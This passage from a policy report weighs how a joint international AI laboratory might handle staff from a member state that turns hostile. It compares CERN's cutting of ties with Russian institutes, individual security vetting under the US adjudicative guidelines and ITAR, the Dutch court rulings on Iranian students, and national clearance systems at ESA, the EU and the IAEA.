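A project could prepare for this by including a clause in every contract from the start that ends the job if the employee's state leaves. Staff would at least know the terms when they signed. The clause might put off good candidates from states whose membership looked shaky, and it would not help against a hostile state that remained a member unless it covered that case too. The Council of Europe's own tribunal has ruled on whether an organisation may use such a power automatically.

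### Spies who worked for other countries

Many known spies worked for a state other than their own. No test aimed at Russians would catch an American who sells secrets to Moscow, so critics of exclusion say it guards against the wrong people.

An invented example shows how far this objection goes. Suppose that a laboratory has 1,000 staff, 50 of them from the hostile state. Each of the 50 has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, everyone else has a 0.1% chance, and people decide independently. The chance of at least one leak is then about 40% from the 50, 61% from the other 950, and 77% overall. Removing the 50 lowers the overall chance to 61%, which is a real gain, but the laboratory is still more likely than not to lose the weights, so it needs strong controls on everybody. With those controls in place, removing the 50 would help less. If the 50 were no more likely to leak than their colleagues,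 removing them would do no more good than removing any other 50 people.

Supporters of exclusion can reply that espionage is only one of their worries. A hostile government can pressure its own citizens in ways it cannot easily use on others, as Reinsalu warned. Staff can also slant decisions without leaking anything, which was the signatories' concern about the 20 or so Russians involved in policy. And people may stop talking freely around such staff. In November 2022 the Council of Europe's Secretary General met a representative of the Belarusian democratic opposition with a high-ranking Russian official in the room. Even if the official was entirely trustworthy, an opposition figure from a country allied with Russia could hardly be expected to assume so.

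These are good reasons to restrict some people's access, but weaker reasons to dismiss them. The Council moved some of its Russian staff to avoid a repeat of that meeting. A diplomat told Pollez that this did not solve the fundamental problem, because "the persons are the same". Somebody open to pressure in one post is just as open to it in the next, so moving people makes a laboratory safer only if the new post gives them no access to anything worth taking.

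## The case for cutting ties with institutes and not with people

CERN cut ties with Russian institutes but let individual Russian scientists stay if they belonged to an institute in another country. A Russian citizen with a job at an Italian university could carry on, while a colleague who did the same work for an institute in Moscow had to stop.

Applying the rule took little new paperwork, and nobody had to examine a scientist's relatives, loyalties or opinion of the war, because a user's contract with CERN already depends on a home institute. When the CERN Council ended its agreement with a country, the contracts of people at that country's institutes ended too. CERN told users that they could keep their contracts "without interruption" if they found a new institute in time.

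### How CERN broke with Russia

On 8 March 2022, twelve days after the invasion, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions. On 25 March it stopped granting contracts of association to newcomers from institutes in Russia and Belarus. It also suspended joint events, and each side's scientists lost their seats on the other's committees. CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), the Council's resolution of 16 June, lists these measures. People who already had contracts could go on working.

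In the June resolution the Council also declared that it intended to end the Russian cooperation agreement when it expired. Research Professional News' *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry* reports that the director-general, Fabiola Gianotti, said this left the door "ajar" for future collaboration. The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024) reports that diplomats in Geneva had expected a short war when they imposed their first sanctions.

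To stop the agreement from renewing automatically, CERN had to give six months' notice, which required the votes of two-thirds of its member states. On 15 December 2023, 17 of the 23 voted in favour, while Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. The motion needed 16 votes, so two more abstentions would have defeated it, although The Geneva Observer called the majority overwhelming.

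CERN ended cooperation with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024. World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024) quotes the resolution's clause to protect individuals, which states that the measures "do not affect the relationship with scientists of Russian nationality affiliated with other institutes". Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reports that three days after the vote, CERN wrote to the Russian participants that any contract running past 30 November would end automatically on that date. They had a little over eleven months to find another employer.

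### Who had to go and who could stay

Before the invasion, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). The Geneva Observer reported about 850 Russians and Belarusians in August 2023 and about 500 that December. Part of this fall may come from a change in who was counted, since the first figure includes several hundred people from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international laboratory at Dubna, north of Moscow, which has its own agreement with CERN.

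The published figures kept falling in 2024. *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted* (The Moscow Times, 2024) quoted a CERN spokesman in September as saying that "less than 500" scientists still belonged to Russian institutes. On 29 November, the day before the agreement ended, *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (Bluewin, 2024) put the number at fewer than 350. Neither outlet explained the difference. The number probably fell because CERN had accepted nobody new from these institutes since March 2022, so the group could only shrink as people moved, finished their work or let their contracts run out. Both numbers are upper limits, and Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* gave "over 400" for the summer of 2024, so the real drop that autumn may have been well under 150.

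Most of these people did not live near Geneva, a CERN spokeswoman told Chemistry World (2024). They lost access to data, visits and a place in an experiment. Those who did live there also lost their right of residence. To stay after any grace period, they needed a work permit, enough money to live on without a job, or asylum.

In *CERN Status and News*, slides for the agencies that fund the experiments, CERN's research director, Joachim Mnich (2023), counted 55 local residents who would face real difficulties if they had to return to Russia. Of these, 37 belonged to Russian institutes and 18 to JINR, and most of the 55 were also essential to running the experiments. Sources told The Geneva Observer that 55 scientists were "mission critical", and these are probably the same people.

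Some of the scientists had signed statements against the Russian government and would have been in danger at home. Physics Today reports that colleagues helped people find new institutes, and that CERN gave priority to scientists who were essential to the accelerator or the experiments. Most of the people in difficulty were ones CERN needed, so it is hard to tell how much help an easily replaced dissident would have received.

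About 90 scientists found new institutes in Europe or the United States and could stay. Compared with the 400 to 500 who were still at Russian institutes in 2024, this is roughly one in six. Far fewer were still looking when the agreement ended. About 100 doctoral students had to leave, but they kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

CERN's own Russian employees did not belong to an outside institute that the Council could cut ties with. CERN (2023) announced that relations would continue with Russian and Belarusian scientists "otherwise affiliated with CERN", a phrase that seems to include these employees. Dismissing them would have needed separate legal grounds. It is unclear how many there were. Mikhail Kovalchuk, the head of Russia's Kurchatov Institute, told TASS that 25 to 30 Russian scientists worked at CERN permanently, whereas T-invariant's *Political particle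 accelerator* (2024) puts the number at about 200. Neither figure separates employees from users.

### Names without institutes

The experiments also had to decide how to credit Russian work. Papers from the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator, list everyone in the collaboration and their institutes. A backlog of more than 100 papers built up before the four large experiments agreed on a solution, which Mnich describes.

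Authors from Russian and Belarusian institutes still sign with their names and, if they have one, their ORCID, a personal identification number for researchers. The line "affiliated with an institute covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN" replaces the name of the institute. The journal receives the full list privately. The papers' acknowledgements omit Russian and Belarusian funding agencies, but an agency can ask the experiment for a certificate of the agency's contribution.

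This applies CERN's general rule on a small scale, since the scientist gets public credit and the institute does not. Physics Today reports that scientists who returned to Russian institutes would stay on the author lists for one more year, like anyone else who leaves an experiment.

### The exception at Dubna

JINR is in Russia, but CERN treats it as an international organisation. The CERN Council partly suspended relations with JINR in March 2022, and their agreement was due to end or renew in January 2025. In June 2024, 13 of the 23 members voted to end the agreement, according to Meduza. That was three votes short of two-thirds, so CERN kept it. The Swiss broadcaster SRF found that only Hungary clearly opposed ending it and that many others abstained, Swissinfo reports.

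According to CERN's *FAQ for those affiliated to JINR*, people at JINR in Dubna can extend their existing contracts up to 27 January 2030, but nobody new from JINR can get one. The ban on new contracts also applies to non-Russians. A former employee told The Insider that Chinese, Vietnamese, German and Czech staff had worked at Dubna. A Czech who joined JINR today could not become a CERN user, while a Russian at JINR who already had a contract in 2022 may still be one.

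Supporters of cutting off JINR say it is international mostly on paper. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on the ATLAS experiment, told Physics Today that JINR works with at least 78 Russian institutes sanctioned over supplies to the Russian military. According to public records, nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its employees are Russian. Borys Grynyov, who represents Ukraine on the CERN Council, called JINR a "backdoor" for Russian spies. CERN's spokesman replied that it does only peaceful research and that its relations with JINR are now symbolic.

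The two votes went different ways because of a few abstentions and a clause that renewed agreements automatically. A joint AI project could instead write its agreements so that an institute loses access unless the members vote to renew. Hesitant members would then have to take responsibility for letting a hostile state's institute in, which is harder than abstaining.

### Other European laboratories

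DESY, the German particle-physics laboratory in Hamburg, seems to have made a similar distinction between institutes and people, but more abruptly. Hannes Jung, a retired DESY physicist who campaigns against scientific sanctions, told Index on Censorship that "all communication channels were cut" and that the laboratory restricted what staff could send from their work email. But Sasha Glazov, a Russian physicist who grew up in Dubna, still worked at DESY in 2024 and publicly criticised the sanctions.

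When the war began, Russia also held shares in European XFEL, the X-ray laser near Hamburg, and belonged to the ESRF, the X-ray laboratory in Grenoble. These ties were closer than Russia's ties with CERN, and neither laboratory could end them by letting a cooperation agreement expire.

Russia is still a full member of ITER, the fusion reactor in France. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported in September that Russia takes part despite EU sanctions, and that the EU faces a dilemma over its reliance on Russian expertise and technology. Olena Lapenko of the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group wants the EU to reconsider Russia's participation. European Pravda's *Чому РФ зберігає співпрацю з європейцями у ядерній сфері* (2026) summarises her argument that Russia supplies parts of the magnets and the vacuum vessel, gains access to technology with possible military uses, and benefits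 from exemptions to the sanctions. She cites CERN as proof that political will matters more than legal obstacles.

Her comparison makes the problem look easier than it is. Russia was an observer at CERN, where it never had a vote and its agreement had an end date. At ITER, it is one of the seven founding members and is building parts of the machine. Political will did matter at CERN, where the first motion passed by one vote and the second failed. But a joint AI project would be more like ITER if the departing state had helped to found it, and the other members might be unable to run the computing centre without that state's chips or engineers.

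### Why stop at the institutes

Some Russian institutes issued statements supporting the invasion, and the CERN Council condemned those statements in March 2022. Hundreds of Russian physicists who worked with CERN signed an open letter against the war, according to Meduza. A rule based on nationality would have treated both groups alike. CERN's rule excluded institutes that backed the war but let physicists who signed the letter keep working once they found another employer.

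People also have some control over where they work, but none over where they were born. A Turkish pilot in the F-35 programme could do nothing to stay once Washington had decided to remove Turkey. A Russian physicist at CERN had almost a year to look for another institute, or more than two years if they acted on the June 2022 declaration.

This approach also benefits the laboratory, which keeps some of the specialists it would otherwise lose and can use the notice period to hand over the work of the rest. Mnich told Physics Today that he thought CERN had mostly managed this, although there might be exceptions "where science will suffer".

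Even Ukraine's education and digital ministries made this distinction in an open letter in October 2026, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukraine has called on the international scientific community to cease cooperation*. They urged foreign universities and publishers to stop working with Russian institutions, but specified that they meant institutional ties and not researchers' citizenship, nationality or ethnic origin. This demand is narrower than the one Ukrainian parliamentarians and others made about Russian staff at the Council of Europe.

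The rule may put little pressure on the hostile state. The Russian foreign ministry called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", but Kovalchuk, whose brother is a long-time friend of Vladimir Putin, said in March 2024 that getting these people back was "basically a gift for us". He had his own reasons to say so, since he favours scientific isolation and his institute stood to gain staff. CERN and its partners also had to replace Russia's contributions, about 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments and tens of millions for upgrading the accelerator.

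### Who can use the way out

Only people who could get a job abroad were able to stay at CERN. This favours established scientists with foreign contacts and anyone whose skills an experiment badly needs. It helps a technician who speaks only Russian, or someone caring for elderly parents in Novosibirsk, much less. Young people lost the most, because CERN had stopped taking newcomers from Russian institutes in March 2022 and they had no contract to transfer. One Russian scientist told T-invariant, in the article Meduza republished, that long-serving colleagues would find positions in Europe but young people in the field had no prospects in Russia.

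*A Science4Peace initiative* (2024), a paper from the group of physicists that Jung helped to found, objects that the Council did much more than end a framework for cooperation. Russian and Belarusian scientists lost access to data and equipment that they jointly own. The distinction between institutes and people does little for a scientist who spent ten years building part of a detector and cannot leave Russia. Defenders can reply that the institute signed the agreement and paid for the detector, but the scientist still loses the work.

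A home state can also stop its scientists from joining another institute to stay in a project. According to T-invariant, some physicists hoped to keep working at CERN by joining JINR or a new "neutral" laboratory, with possible offices in Armenia, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey or South Africa. CERN's ban on new people from JINR blocked part of that plan. Kovalchuk then forbade employees of the Kurchatov Institute and its affiliates to take a JINR affiliation, and he claimed that 80% of the scientists affected by CERN's decision worked for his institute. A government that wanted its AI researchers back could do the same, or threaten the families of those who took jobs abroad.

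### Why it gives little protection against leaks

Changing employers, like changing passports, does not change a person's relatives or knowledge. A Russian who moves from an institute in Moscow to one in Bologna also keeps the same access to the experiment. The Moscow director can no longer order the scientist home or stop their salary, but other kinds of pressure remain. CERN's procedure did not test for these, since it required only the usual declaration from the new institute.

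The rule may also send knowledge to the hostile state, because staff who cannot find a job elsewhere have to go home, where the government has good reason to employ them. The president of the Russian Academy of Sciences said in February 2026 that a programme to find work for physicists returning from CERN would start that year and that many had already come back, according to RIA Novosti's *В РАН рассказали о программе трудоустройства физиков, вернувшихся из ЦЕРН* (2026). He expects them to help with Russia's large research facilities. Glazov warned in Physics Today that young physicists cut off from CERN might turn to work that supports the Russian military. Removing people by nationality has the same drawback on a larger scale, because it also sends home those whom another institute would have hired.

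None of this was much of a problem for CERN, because it had almost no secrets to protect. It could let people from Russian institutes keep working until the agreement expired, and let departing students use its data for another year. An AI laboratory could make the same offer to people working on research it plans to publish, but it could hardly let a departing student keep access to its model weights for a year.

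The rule would also affect few people in a laboratory that hired most of its researchers directly, as the independence argument recommends. It applies only to users and secondees, who have an institute that the project can cut ties with.

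## The case for judging each person separately

In an individual risk assessment, officials examine a person's relatives, money, conduct and access to find out whether a hostile government has a hold over them, then decide what that person may see. Nationality and employer are easy to look up, but neither is evidence of such a hold. Two citizens of the departing state can receive different decisions, and a citizen of a loyal member state can fail the assessment.

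Many governments already judge their own officials and contractors individually. The United States publishes its criteria, so an outsider can apply them to a case.

### The American guidelines

Officials decide on American security clearances using the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, which took effect in June 2017 and come from the Director of National Intelligence, acting as Security Executive Agent. The guidelines cover thirteen subjects, including debt, alcohol, criminal conduct and the handling of secrets. Officials weigh good and bad information together, an approach called the whole-person concept. They consider how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened and whether somebody could use it to apply pressure. They must refuse if any doubt remains. Because "there is no positive test for allegiance", they cannot ask for proof of loyalty and can only look for signs that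 it is missing.

Guideline B, on foreign influence, deals with what others might get a person to do. Nine things can count against the person:

- contact with a foreign relative, friend or colleague, if it creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation
- ties that might make the person want to help a foreigner or a foreign government by passing on secrets
- failure to report such ties when the rules require it
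- counterintelligence information suggesting that the person's access is too risky
- sharing a home with somebody, of any citizenship, if the relationship creates a heightened risk
- substantial business, money or property abroad
- unauthorised association with a known or suspected foreign intelligence agent
- signs that foreigners are trying to make the person more vulnerable
- conduct, especially abroad, that exposes the person to pressure

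Six things can count in the person's favour:

- the relationship, the country or the relatives' jobs make it unlikely that the person will ever have to choose sides
- the foreign tie is so weak, or the person's ties to the United States are so deep, that the person would put American interests first
- the contact is casual and infrequent
- the contact is official business, or the head of the agency approved it
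- the person promptly reported contacts, requests or threats
- the foreign property or business is too small or routine to give anyone leverage

Having a mother abroad does not disqualify anyone. The concern is that somebody could use her to put pressure on the staff member, and that risk depends partly on where she lives and whether its government tries to get secrets from Americans.

Guideline C, on foreign preference, deals with what a person has already done for another country. A second citizenship is not disqualifying unless it conflicts with American interests or the person hides it. Officials look at whether someone has:

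- applied for another citizenship
- concealed a foreign passport
- crossed the American border without using an American one
- worked for a foreign government or army, or otherwise served foreign interests against American ones
- used foreign citizenship to protect business interests unlawfully
- taken steps to give up American citizenship

Officials can discount concerns about a second citizenship if the person got it through birth or parents, used it only before becoming American, or offers to renounce it. They can also do so if the other country poses little risk, if American authorities approved the person's foreign activity, or if the citizenship and its benefits do not harm national security.

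Some applicants with foreign ties are granted access to sensitive information, and others are denied it. In a case published by the Department of Defense (2017), an applicant with ties to Afghanistan asked for a hearing and was granted access under an earlier edition of the guidelines. In another case (Department of Defense, 2018), the applicant chose a decision on the written record and was denied access. Two cases are too few to show whether the hearing made the difference.

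### One engineer, before and after the break

Dana, a hypothetical engineer, is 38 and a citizen of the departing state. She has worked at the laboratory for nine years and has access to the model weights. Her husband is a citizen of the host state, and their children go to school there. Her parents, retired teachers, live in the departing state. She phones them every Sunday, visits each summer and owns a third of their flat. Last spring a former classmate offered her well-paid consulting work, and she reported the message to the security office the same day.

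The American guidelines are about loyalty to the United States, and the government normally clears only its own citizens. To use the guidelines, a joint project would have to replace the United States in them with itself and its remaining members. It would also have to drop much of Guideline C, because all its staff are citizens of some state and most use that state's passport.

Before the break, Dana passes vetting easily. Her parents live in a friendly country and have no government role, and nobody has an obvious way to pressure her through them. She has held her citizenship since birth.

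After the break, her conduct has not changed, but her parents now live under a government with a strong reason to press her. The first item on the list for Guideline B therefore counts against her. The classmate's offer may count too, as a possible attempt to make her more vulnerable. Her share of the flat matters little compared with her home and salary in the host state. In her favour, she reported the offer at once, and her nine years at the laboratory and her family tie her to the host state. But weekly calls to her parents are not casual contact, and nobody can rule out that she will one day have to choose between their safety and protecting the weights.

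If officials must refuse whenever they have doubts, Dana probably loses her access to the weights. However, the American guidelines allow approval with an exception where specific measures can control the risk. For example, she might keep writing code but need a second person present to open the weights.

One hypothetical colleague does better than Dana in vetting, and another does worse. Tomas has the same passport as Dana, but he left the country at four and has no relatives there, so he passes. Ines is a citizen of a remaining member state, but she has hidden large gambling debts from the security office, so she fails. Excluding staff by nationality would remove Dana and Tomas and keep Ines.

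Dana loses the access that mattered most whether she is excluded or individually assessed, so the difference is smaller for her than supporters of individual assessment might like. But if she is assessed, she learns the reason, can dispute it, and may keep a job.

### From birthplace to contacts in American arms exports

The United States has also let foreign companies judge their own staff in this way. Its International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control exports of American military goods and technical data, including what foreign companies may do with them after receiving them. Under the older rules, an American licence for a Canadian company usually covered only employees whose sole citizenship was Canadian, unless it named others. To comply, companies had to discriminate against dual nationals, according to the NATO Association of Canada.

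General Motors of Canada sent employees home from a division that built military vehicles because they held other citizenships, although they were Canadian citizens or permanent residents. Six of them filed complaints, according to the Canadian HR Reporter. The company settled with them in July 2007 (Ontario Human Rights Commission, *Human rights settlement reached with General Motors of Canada Ltd*, 2007).

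Bell Helicopter took 24 people off an American military contract at its plant near Montreal, including one who had been with the company for almost 20 years. Their countries of origin included China, Haiti and Venezuela. Bell had asked Washington for a waiver but didn't get one, according to the Canadian HR Reporter's *U.S. policy forces Montreal company to remove 24 workers from project*. A Haitian-born Canadian whom Bell had turned down for an internship complained to Quebec's human rights commission, the Commission des droits de la personne et des droits de la jeunesse, which announced in *Application des normes ITAR* (2008) that Bell had settled with him. Defence companies in Australia faced the same conflict between American rules and anti-discrimination law, and asked state tribunals for exemptions from the anti-discrimination law.

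The new rule, in the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011), took effect that August as section 126.18. Thirty-two parties had commented on the draft, and most of them criticised the old rule for its paperwork and its conflict with human-rights laws abroad. Under the new one, a foreign employer may give unclassified American military data to employees with other citizenships if it guards against diversion. It can do this in either of two ways:

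- It can require a security clearance from the host government.
- It can screen employees for "substantive contacts" with countries on an American list of restricted destinations, and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Substantive contacts include regular travel to a listed country, a home there, business relationships there, pay from that country, continued allegiance to it, and recent contact with its agents, brokers or nationals. Nationality alone does not bar anyone, but an employee with such contacts counts as a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. The employer must keep its screening records for five years and show them to American officials on request.

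One commenter wanted to keep the birthplace test and named three engineers whom American prosecutors had charged with passing on military secrets: Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia. The State Department replied that all three were naturalised Americans, so neither version of the rule would have affected them, and that all three would have failed the contacts test anyway. The second point is weaker than it sounds. Prosecutors had investigated the men's contacts by then, whereas a company with a questionnaire might never have learned of them. (How well screening picks out leakers is a matter for the espionage record.)

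The Department also said it did not intend to refuse people merely for having relatives in a listed country, if there was no risk of diversion. But the regulation counts contact with a listed country's "nationals", which would include Dana's parents if the departing state were on the list. On a literal reading, her Sunday phone calls would then make her a presumed risk.

Nationality still matters in the eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, as of June 2026. Companies may use the screening route only where local law stops them from using a simpler one, which clears regular employees whose only citizenships are in NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. Turkey is in NATO, so a Turkish engineer at a Dutch company can qualify by citizenship, even though the United States removed Turkey from the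 F-35 programme. A Canadian who also has a Haitian passport does not qualify by citizenship and needs screening or American approval.

Section 126.18 covers international organisations, so it could apply to the employees of a joint AI laboratory that received American military data. The State Department refused to extend it to universities, and agency workers qualify only if they work full-time for the company and the agency has no part in the work. Most users and some secondees would therefore fall outside it.

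### The Dutch rule on Iranians

The Netherlands tried a nationality rule and lost in court three times. In December 2006 the UN Security Council had told states to prevent Iranians from receiving specialised teaching that could help Iran's nuclear programme. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wijziging Sanctieregeling Iran 2007* (2008) barred Iranian citizens from five nuclear sites, including the Delft research reactor and the plants of the uranium enrichment company Urenco, with no possibility of exemption. It also required Iranians to get a ministerial exemption for specialised courses above bachelor's level in nine fields, such as rocket fuels and laser enrichment.

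The ministry knew that the rule was too broad, and conceded in its explanatory note that Iran would not necessarily benefit from what refugees or dual Dutch-Iranian citizens learned. Nasser Kalantar, a dual citizen, had worked as a nuclear physicist at the University of Groningen since 1993, but he could no longer attend meetings at nuclear sites such as Petten, according to UKrant's *Kalantar is waiting for the apology*. A student, a doctoral researcher, a professor and a campaign group sued, according to the claimants' press release (*Gerechtshof*, berthub.eu).

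On 3 February 2010 the district court in The Hague ruled that the provisions were not binding. The government appealed but also rewrote them. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2010) dropped the site ban because barring people from buildings was too far removed from the UN's aim of stopping the transfer of knowledge. It also described the exemption procedure as an individual assessment, aimed only at Iranians who posed a risk. But only Iranians had to apply, so the state still used nationality to choose whom to assess.

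On 26 April 2011 the appeal court upheld the first ruling, according to what the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The Supreme Court did the same on 14 December 2012. It held that the Netherlands could comply with the UN sanctions without distinguishing between Iranians and others, according to DutchNews' *Ban on Iranian students is discriminatory, says supreme court* (2012). The state had claimed this was impossible, but other countries had done it.

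The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2013) then extended the exemption requirement for sensitive subjects to people of all nationalities, including Dutch students. The education minister had to grant an exemption unless the risk of helping Iran's weapons programme was unacceptably high. At the same time, the ministry cut its list of subjects to six entries, all at Delft. The most useful lesson for a laboratory is probably that assessing everyone takes a lot of work, which gives managers a reason to decide which few things need protecting.

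Such restrictions do not always stay narrow. After the UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2026) revived the exemption procedure, again for all nationalities. It covers fourteen much broader fields, including advanced computer simulation and related computer science.

The judgment would not bind a joint project directly, since Dutch courts do not normally decide on an international organisation's staff rules. The claimants also had a strong case. *The Thin Line Between Deference and Indifference* (Busstra, 2014) describes them as scholars with both Dutch and Iranian nationality, so the Netherlands was discriminating against its own citizens. A laboratory whose member state had just turned hostile could argue that it faced a more urgent danger, but it would still have to explain why it could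 not apply the same test to everybody.

### Time, money and missing records

Individual assessment is slow. In October 2020 the Pentagon sent an applicant its concerns about foreign influence, and a judge refused the clearance on 27 May 2022, more than 19 months later (Coacher, 2022). The pandemic may have added to the delay. In June 2011 a Dutch member of parliament asked how many exemptions under the Iran rule the government had refused. The reply took eight months, partly because the procedure in such cases is long (Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2012). By comparison, the Pentagon gave the Turkish F-35 personnel 55 days to leave.

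Supporters can answer that the laboratory could suspend Dana's access to the weights on the first day and take three months to finish its review, much as American officials can suspend a clearance while they decide. It could also assess staff from every member state when they join and keep their files up to date. It would then already know about Dana's parents and their flat, and would only have to decide what the break had changed.

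Screening also costs money. *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011), from the law firm Akin Gump, called the new compliance requirements "extraordinary". Hainsworth's *Dual-national rules risk human rights violations* (2011) reported that Canadian companies still had to take care to comply with both ITAR and Canadian privacy and human-rights law. But nationality rules cost money too. *Final U.S. ITAR Rule on Dual- and Third-Country Nationals Raises New Challenges*, from the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, notes that companies had fought and settled expensive discrimination claims under the old nationality rule. For a laboratory guarding model weights, a few months of investigators' pay for screening is a small part of the budget.

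Missing records are a more serious problem, because a hostile state will not help investigators check what applicants tell them. If Dana says her father taught chemistry, investigators may be unable to confirm it. They can still use travel records, bank accounts, former colleagues and relatives who have emigrated. Outsiders sometimes find a great deal, as when Bild identified the father of a Council of Europe official as a general in Russian intelligence. But an ordinary informer would leave fewer traces than a general.

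The rule on doubt makes this worse. If officials refuse everyone whose background they cannot verify, they will refuse most people who grew up in the departing state, and individual assessment becomes exclusion by nationality. A laboratory could avoid that by responding to a missing record with closer controls instead of refusal. It would have to accept some extra risk, and the remaining members would have to agree on someone they trusted to make the judgement.

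### Bias under another name

American officials may not discriminate by national origin when they decide on clearances. But people with parents in a hostile country mostly come from that country, so a test of foreign ties will always weigh more heavily on people of that origin. Defenders of the test reply that it does so for a reason connected with the risk, and that people like Tomas benefit from the distinction between ties and origin.

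Outsiders find it hard to tell whether officials have judged a person's ties or origin. American authorities barred a Canadian pilot of Pakistani origin from training, for reasons they kept secret, and lifted the ban four years later, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Commission des droits de la personne v. Bombardier Inc*. The aircraft maker Bombardier had relied on the American decision to refuse him a course in Montreal. In November 2010 a Quebec tribunal ordered Bombardier to pay him more than $300,000 and found that the American measures disproportionately affected people from Muslim countries, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Quebec Human Rights Tribunal orders large damage award against Bombardier*. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Bombardier, holding that nobody had proved a link between the pilot's origin and the American decision.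 Such proof would have been very hard to find because the reasons were secret.

A laboratory could reduce this danger by asking all staff with the same access the same questions, giving written reasons, and letting people respond to those reasons before a panel. The Council of Europe's members asked for risk assessments of only its Russian staff, which is closer to the Dutch procedure of 2010 than to that of 2013. Sometimes the laboratory will be unable to give written reasons because the evidence is secret. Hammarskjöld would not act on evidence he could not see, but a director-general guarding model weights might find that rule too risky. The director-general could instead let a few panel members with security clearance see the evidence on the employee's behalf.

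## Who vets staff, and what happens when a vetting state leaves

Panel members who read secret evidence about a colleague need a security clearance, and so does anyone who works near the model weights. A laboratory has no intelligence service and no right to search police records, so it has to rely on its member states to issue clearances. In most multinational organisations that hold secrets, each member state vets its own citizens and the others accept the result.

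### How one state's clearance becomes everyone's

Under a 1997 agreement on the security of information, each NATO member must clear its own nationals before they start work that involves information classified Confidential or higher. Members must also help each other with these checks on request.

The *Security Regulations* (2020) of the European Space Agency (ESA) describe the procedure in more detail. ESA develops rockets and satellites, some of them for military or police use. Its security office lists the posts that involve classified information and requests a clearance for each person in those posts. The request goes to the person's national security authority, the government office responsible for protecting classified information in their country.

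That authority investigates at least the last five years of the person's life for Confidential and Secret information, and normally ten for Top Secret. It checks much the same things as the American investigation, and no single bad finding requires it to refuse clearance. A clearance lasts up to ten years, or up to five for Top Secret.

The authority then tells ESA the outcome, and ESA decides whether to grant its own permission, which cannot outlast the clearance. ESA is required to record only the level, date and period of validity. If Portugal clears an engineer, ESA learns of the clearance, but not necessarily what Portuguese officials found out about the engineer's debts or family.

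The European Commission does much the same under its *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (2015). It sends the person's questionnaire to the state under whose nationality it appointed them, and may then authorise access for up to five years. If the state's answer is unfavourable, the person can ask for a hearing and the Commission can ask the state to explain, but the state need only disclose what its own law permits. If the state confirms its finding, the Commission must refuse access. The Council of the European Union uses the same test of "loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability". In September 2026, EU governments were still negotiating a common regulation on information security for all EU institutions, according to a list of documents published by the Austrian Parliament (2026).

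Some people get access with less scrutiny. National experts on loan to the Commission are cleared by their own governments, and the Commission relies entirely on those governments' vetting. Members of the Commission need no clearance, since their office entitles them to see secrets. ESA can likewise admit people whose posts give them access under their own country's law, if their national authority vouches for them in writing. Ministers and council delegates in a joint AI project would probably expect similar treatment, so a laboratory that vetted every engineer could still have to show its secrets to a hostile state's delegate.

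National vetting can also make nationality a criterion where an organisation did not intend it. The UK government's *Clearance and classification*, a guide for space companies, says that people who need clearance must have an "acceptable nationality profile", for example no second citizenship of a restricted country. ESA's investigators have to consider whether citizenship of a non-member state exposes somebody to pressure. ESA's vacancy notice *ESEC Zone 5 Security Specialist* requires applicants to be eligible for clearance by their own national authorities. A laboratory that promised to ignore nationality might therefore find that some member states still considered it when vetting staff.

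### What the IAEA and CERN do instead

CERN does not require security clearances for its staff because it publishes its results. The IAEA holds secrets, but its members include states that would never accept one another's clearances, so it relies mainly on its employees' promises of confidentiality and on limiting what each of them sees. Under a safeguards document reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), staff may reveal confidential information only to the Director General and to colleagues the Director General has authorised to receive it because their duties require it.

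States can also vet inspectors themselves, because they have the right to reject them. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, a proposed inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months. According to the IAEA (2013), one purpose of the protocol is to simplify these appointments. But states can also reject inspectors for reasons other than vetting. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, and the Director General, Rafael Grossi, protested publicly.

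Iran has also accused the IAEA of failing to keep secrets. In a note the agency published in 2021, Iran called leaks and unauthorised access over two decades "a critical challenge" to cooperation. Iran had its own reasons for discrediting the inspectors, but Robert Kelley, a former inspector, also concluded that the agency's security culture needed to reach a high standard for classified work.

For the most dangerous information, the IAEA borrowed people whom states had already cleared. Kelley (2023) describes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* how inspectors learned, after Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, that it had drawings and instructions for a nuclear bomb from Pakistan. The agency had few weapons experts, and its members agreed that two suitably cleared inspectors from two nuclear-weapon states would read the documents and look for equipment that could make the device.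 Neither state had sole control of the inquiry, and both already knew how to build a bomb. A joint AI project could not use this method so easily, since many of its staff would need to work with the model weights every day.

### Klaus Fuchs and the British assurance

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist, joined the Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain after the Nazis took power the next year. In 1934 the German consul in Bristol told the local police that he was a communist. The report was true, but MI5, the British security service, gave it little weight because it came from the Gestapo, which had reason to denounce refugees.

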